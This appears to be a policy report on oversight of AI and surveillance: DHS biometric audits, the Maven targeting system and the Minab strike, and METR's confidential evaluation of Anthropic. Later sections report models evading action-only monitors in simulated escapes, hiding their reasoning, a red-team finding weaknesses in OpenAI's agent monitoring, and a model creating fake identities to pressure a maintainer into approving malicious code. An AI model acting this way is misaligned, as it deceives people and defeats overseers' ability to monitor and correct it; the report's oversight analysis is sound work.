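The department's internal privacy checks have weakened too. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* criticizes the short preliminary review the department used to justify the app. The department is supposed to write a fuller privacy assessment for new systems that collect personal information. It filed 24 of these in 2024, eight in 2025 and none in the first months of 2026, according to FedScoop's *DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show* (2026).

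### The inspector general's biometric audit

On January 29, 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked Joseph Cuffari, the department's inspector general, for an audit. Their letter (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026) asked, among other things, whether the department records false positives when agents use biometric data in the field. The question matters because nobody can calculate an error rate without such a record.

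Six days later, Cuffari announced an audit of how the department collects, manages, shares and secures biometric and personal data in immigration enforcement. In a letter to the two senators, Cuffari (2026) promised that the audit would address "a number of" their questions. But its stated objective is compliance with law and policy on handling data, with no mention of accuracy. The auditors could do this work well and find that the department stores every photograph properly without learning how often the app names the wrong person.

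Another of Cuffari's reviews might fill part of the gap. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Reviews of DHS Immigration Enforcement Programs and Operations* (2026) also announces a study of how the department avoids arresting US citizens. If auditors traced each mistaken arrest to its cause, they would learn whether it began with a false match.

The office gave no completion date for the biometric audit, and no report appears to be public yet. The delay is unsurprising because the department had revoked some of the office's database access and a funding lapse paused most of its reviews in the spring.

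Cuffari's office did publish the results of a related audit in September 2026, on the face-recognition cameras that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses to check airline passengers' identities. The detailed findings are classified, but the public summary reports a "significant weakness" in protecting passengers' data, according to Cope and Ladun (2026) in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*. A vendor could extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without the agency's knowledge, according to Kimery (2026) in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images*. The audit shows that the office can find technical faults when it has access to a system. It could publish a similar summary on Mobile Fortify even if it had to classify the details.

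### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System is a Palantir-powered platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find and manage targets. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the system helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, and 13,000 in the first month.

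On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Reported death tolls range from 156 to more than 175, including about 120 children. The table shows what is publicly known about the cause.

| Question | The press | Congress | The Pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the US fire the missile? | Very probably; video showed a US-made Tomahawk, and officials described a preliminary finding of US responsibility | Relies on press reports | Has not publicly accepted responsibility |
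| Was the intelligence out of date? | Yes, according to unnamed officials | Has asked | Has published no findings |
| Did Maven propose or display the school as a target? | Some reports blame over-reliance on AI, but none has produced Maven's records | Has asked | Confirms only that it used AI tools in the war |
| Did a person check the target? | Some reports mention ignored warnings | Has asked | Has published no findings |

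The press has contributed by far the most. ProPublica notes that open-source investigators, who work from public images and records, surfaced the video within days. Reuters reported the preliminary finding on March 5. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) adds that the officials who prepared the targets appeared to have used outdated intelligence. President Trump nevertheless said in June, "I don't think it was us."

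The evidence about AI is much weaker. In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote of an "AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data" in Minab, but they cited public reports and released no independent evidence, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter therefore doesn't corroborate those reports.

"Over-reliance on AI" could also mean several things. An old database may have labeled the school as part of the military compound, in which case an analyst with a paper map might have made the same mistake. Maven may have analyzed a recent image incorrectly. The system may also have displayed a warning that nobody read. Updating the database would fix only the first problem.

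The pace of the strikes may have contributed, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a check. Checking each of 1,000 targets for an extra half hour would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. A military command fighting a war could find that many people, and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets well in advance.

The Pentagon had been losing the people who do this work. The Intercept (2026) reports that an inspector general found that parts of the department had stopped funding the data platform for tracking civilian harm and had lost many of the staff. Central Command, which is running the war, had one full-time civilian-protection employee left, down from more than ten, according to an October letter published by the Office of Representative Jason Crow (2026).

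Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," not whether a human or a machine makes the decision. This is persuasive as a general rule, but a check afterwards would not have saved the children in Minab and could only help prevent similar strikes.

### What the Pentagon has not published

The most important missing document is the report of the military's investigation. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, reported that investigators were believed to have finished in May. In July a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was still ongoing. Both could be true if senior officers were reviewing a finished draft. O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the findings remained unpublished.

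The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the department also delayed a separate intelligence review. On February 10, eighteen days before the strike, the Pentagon's inspector general completed a little-noticed classified joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, was integrating Maven. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists the evaluation's title in a later memo. The evaluation may not have covered outdated maps, but if it warned of them, the public should know whether anyone acted on the warning. A one-page summary could safely tell them.

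Congress has so far mostly written letters. In March, House members asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). In October, the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed briefing on the Trump administration's use of AI to inform military operations, including AI-related document retention policies, vendor contracts and cybersecurity safeguards (Wilkinson, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, 2026). Asking about retention was sensible because a later investigation can't use logs that officials have deleted.

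Senators from both parties also put a provision in their version of the annual defense bill that would bar Hegseth from spending more than a quarter of his office's travel money until he handed over the unredacted investigation. The House version would require the Pentagon to extend its rules on autonomous weapons to AI that plans missions and selects targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

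Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and will be able to issue subpoenas. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) covers what legislators should ask defense officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. The best place to start would be Maven's entry for this site, which should show when someone last updated the description of the building, who nominated it as a target, what the software displayed, and how long the reviewer looked at it.

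The Pentagon's inspector general could do this work too. The office is already evaluating whether US forces in Latin America followed the military's six-phase process for choosing and striking targets (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle*). The same method would work for Central Command, with Maven's logs as additional evidence. The inspectors general must also coordinate their oversight of the war. In May, the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) published a letter reminding the chair of their council that the law requires one of them to take the lead.

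### What overseers elsewhere have done

Britain provides the clearest published example of error rates that differ by group. In December 2025, the Home Office released tests of the software police used to search their national database for faces. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had found that at one setting the software gave false matches for 0.04 percent of white people, 4 percent of Asian people and 5.5 percent of Black people. The *Guardian* reported that police leaders had ordered a stricter setting that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the order when forces complained of losing leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent.

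The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. In August it had published a favorable audit of face recognition at two Welsh police forces. That audit is consistent with the finding of bias because it concerned how the forces handled data, but the episode shows why an auditor should ask for every accuracy test an agency has commissioned.

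In 2025, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's panel of technical advisers published a guide to judging whether a use of AI in covert surveillance is proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the intrusion. The guide should help officials and judges ask better questions before an operation, but it doesn't measure what a system did.

Canada's NSIRA began a review of AI across the national security agencies in early 2026. It can follow a case from one department to another, which is useful for auditing AI because one agency may collect data, a second run a model on it and a third act on the result. The review covers how the agencies define, use and govern AI, so it should at least produce a good list of those uses.

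The Netherlands Court of Audit, which works for parliament, compiled a list of 433 AI systems at 70 public bodies in October 2024 and found only 5 percent of them in the public register. The CTIVD, which oversees the Dutch intelligence services, has direct access to their systems, so it could go further than most overseers and test a model where it runs.

Australia's National Audit Office reported in February 2025 that the country's tax office had not completed ethics assessments for about three-quarters of the AI models it was using. The auditors compared each model with its paperwork, a method that would also work in a security agency.

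Overseers in all four countries have done useful work on the early steps of an audit. None appears to have published an error rate for an AI system that an intelligence agency uses, or tested how often the agency's staff overrule the system.

### Can auditors rerun the software?

On a hopeful view, AI could make secret decisions easier to check. An analyst may forget why she approved a target in February, and she can't make the decision again knowing only what she knew then. Software can log everything it displays, and auditors can rerun it on the same input. For example, they could repeat 200,000 face searches at a stricter setting and count how many false matches disappear.

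Auditors can repeat a search from last March only if the agency has kept the model, settings and database it used then. If a vendor updates its model every month and an audit takes a year, the findings may describe a version that is no longer in use. The agency should therefore store every version it puts into service and test each update on the same set of cases before anyone relies on it.

Deeks warns that vendors may also misrepresent how reliable their systems are or resist sharing data and algorithms with the government, and Patel cites this as a reason not to rely on vendors. The problem is growing as the Pentagon brings more vendors into secret work. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, whose technology the Pentagon plans to deploy on its classified networks. A vendor may know little about how its product performs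 on those networks. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't know what role, if any, its model Claude had played in the Minab strike, although Maven reportedly used Claude at the time.

Auditors can test a sealed copy of a model without reading its code, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle than vendors may suggest. The government has to insist on this access before it signs the contract, when it has the most bargaining power. The contract should let overseers test any version the agency has used and require the vendor to keep each version for several years.

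Language models are harder to audit. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help an auditor, but this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

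The finding matters a great deal for a model that summarizes intelligence or recommends a target, but hardly affects face recognition, which produces a score and no explanation. Auditors should treat the model's written reasons, like an official's, as claims to test. They could give it the same file with one fact changed, such as a note that a building is now a school, and see whether the recommendation changes. They would have to repeat the test many times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

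Logs of a model's actions may not be enough either. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent ones evaded a monitor with access only to their actions more often than older ones did. They were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that a model in an intelligence agency would hide anything. But an agency that lets a model search databases and send messages on its own will be harder to audit than one that only has it draft summaries.

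The hopeful argument is therefore strongest for narrow systems such as face matching, if the law requires agencies to keep old versions and logs. It is weakest for general-purpose models that act on their own, and agencies should keep those out of decisions to detain or strike people until someone can test them properly. Few inspectors general have staff who could run such tests today. Most people with the relevant experience work for AI developers or for outside evaluators who have confidential access to the developers' systems.

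## Outside evaluators with confidential access to AI companies

An authority that enforces limits on AI will need people who can see company secrets, because most of the evidence of a breach is inside the companies. Suppose a law required a developer to slow down once AI was doubling the pace of the developer's research. To enforce it, the authority would need internal test scores, records of computing power and interviews with staff. Watching product launches would not be enough, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

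Anthropic's safety policy has a similar threshold, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the pace of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Judging whether that has happened requires data that Anthropic holds. In August 2026 it began showing some of the data to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI.

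### What METR was allowed to see

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data, which included figures on several stages of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

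Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. The evaluators therefore relied on records the company supplied, and had some of the same difficulty as auditors who receive extracts of data but can't log in to the system themselves.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. An enforcement authority might well want that figure, and readers know it is missing only because METR disclosed the change.

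METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. That was a sensible precaution, but Tirole's worry about future jobs as a hidden reward applies to the whole field, because AI companies are the obvious employers for people with an evaluator's skills.

### What METR estimated

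METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests.

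METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher described trying far more ideas because AI saved a day or two of work on each, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### What Anthropic redacted

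Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and explain whether a finding depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

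Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than many that government agencies give for secrecy. A rival who learned which research methods were working could copy them, which would hurt Anthropic and also speed up the development METR was there to measure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, made the commercial argument publicly and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic made the final decision about its own secrets, so outsiders can't tell whether a range or a rounded figure would have been safe to publish.

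Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Earlier in 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Findings about whether an agent might misbehave probably help competitors less than findings about how to do research faster.

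### What an outside reader can infer

The published version supports some of METR's conclusions much better than others.

| Question | What readers can use | What they must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are test scores rising faster? | The index, with its ranges and METR's reservations | The unreleased models' scores |
| Is AI the main cause? | METR's guess of about 80 percent | Most of the reasons for it |
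| Could more computing power explain it? | METR's confident "no" | The computing records |
| Will the acceleration continue? | METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck | The analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts |
| How much computing power goes to safety? | Nothing | Nothing, because METR did not finish the check |

The newer, unreleased models matter a great deal to the first answer because they make it much less likely that progress jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for that explanation.

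Readers can also work out what the estimate would imply. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, notes that models improve through both greater computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so that speedup would require four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find.

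The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If labor counted for two-thirds instead of half, the same acceleration would require only about three to five times the labor, before the adjustment for harder ideas. Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. But that figure comes from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

METR's record gives some reason to believe the parts nobody can check. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence apparently changed their minds. But the finding was not clearly against Anthropic's interests, because faster progress may attract investors even though it worries people concerned about safety, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Calvert's test gives more weight to a finding its author would rather not have made, so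 it helps more in judging METR than in judging Anthropic's cooperation.

### The August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. The private version was less definite, with a central estimate of an acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

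In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

Anthropic's sentence was literally consistent with its best estimate. But 1.97 is so close to 2 that leaving out the uncertainty changed what a reader would conclude, especially since 2 was also the threshold in the company's policy. On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR may not have caused the announcement,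 since an earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic might imminently meet the threshold.

The reviews have become more thorough. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions were not specific enough. Anthropic's report also relied on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

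### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from a company's staff, who may be unsure how much they can safely disclose. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

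The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without the investigation's findings and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has not approved. OpenAI does not appear to have stopped cooperating with METR. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses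 that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less, because they can't tell where the limit was. Existing law gives them little help. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators. A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could name the employees who may answer questions, define what they may share and forbid the company from punishing honest answers within those terms.

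### Government testers

A voluntary evaluator needs a company's consent for each project. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. It has some protection because it works with several companies and, according to its *Updates*, had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. However much it raises, it still needs a company's permission.

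Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need donors, and it can draw on government knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons. It publishes general findings, such as its December warning that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. But British law doesn't require companies to give it their models, so it too relies on their cooperation. Testers also need supervision. Anthropic reported that during one of the institute's tests, its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

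The US government has more power over companies but has told the public less. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

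By early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Some of the tests should stay secret, because a company could train a model to pass a test it had seen, and results on weapons could help an attacker. The rules don't need the same protection. Thompson's standard would require the government to publish who decides, on what grounds and how a company can appeal. Without published rules, outsiders can't distinguish a safety decision from a political one. That matters all the more here because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a few months before the Commerce Department acted against it.

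The European Union has gone furthest toward compulsory access. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses risks a fine. The power mainly covers models offered in the EU, so it may not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research elsewhere.

### Proposals for independent audits

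Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what meaningful independent evaluation would require. Current proposals answer parts of that question, and older kinds of auditing can help answer the rest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four "assurance levels", ranging from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the levels to see how thorough an audit was. METR's work at Anthropic was unusually deep, but it lasted eleven weeks and depended on the company's cooperation, so it should not count as a check against deliberate deception.

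METR suggested in 2025 that companies could share the most sensitive information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur, an AI news summarizer. METR recognized that disclosure rules might expose commercial secrets or discourage developers from looking for risks. An auditor can reduce the second danger by running the tests itself, if the company is required to give it access.

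Companies have reason to worry that auditors will leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. Even so, in 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and they later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on company premises would reduce the risk, but auditors would then need control of their own notes, as the Senate committee learned in the CIA's reading room.

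The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Rechecking a smokestack's emissions is also easier than rechecking an estimate of research speed at an AI company.

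| Proposal | Weakness it removes | Weakness it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A legal right of access | The company can refuse data or cancel a check | Officials may lack expertise or use the power politically |
| A regulator assigns the auditor and pays from a common fund | The auditor needs to please the company to get work | Staff may still hope for jobs at AI companies |
| The auditor may publish its conclusions and flag every redaction | The company can hide that evidence is missing | Readers still can't check the evidence |
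| A neutral official rules on redactions | The company decides alone what to withhold | The official needs expertise and may defer to the company |
| A second auditor re-examines the secret evidence | Everything depends on one auditor's judgment | More people know the secrets, and both auditors may make the same mistake |

Congress could get some of these benefits without a new law. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and would want legislators to see METR's full assessment. A committee could then compare the redacted and unredacted versions and report whether the hidden evidence supports the estimate. It would need technical staff to do this well, and a subpoena can't produce results from checks that nobody carried out, such as the one on computing power.

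The redactions could also expire. Research secrets in this field lose their value quickly, so a company could keep most of what it withholds secret for twelve months and have to justify any extension to someone outside the company. Information that would help an attacker could stay secret for longer. On that schedule, most of the evidence behind METR's 2026 estimate would become public in November 2027, and other researchers could check whether METR had interpreted it correctly.
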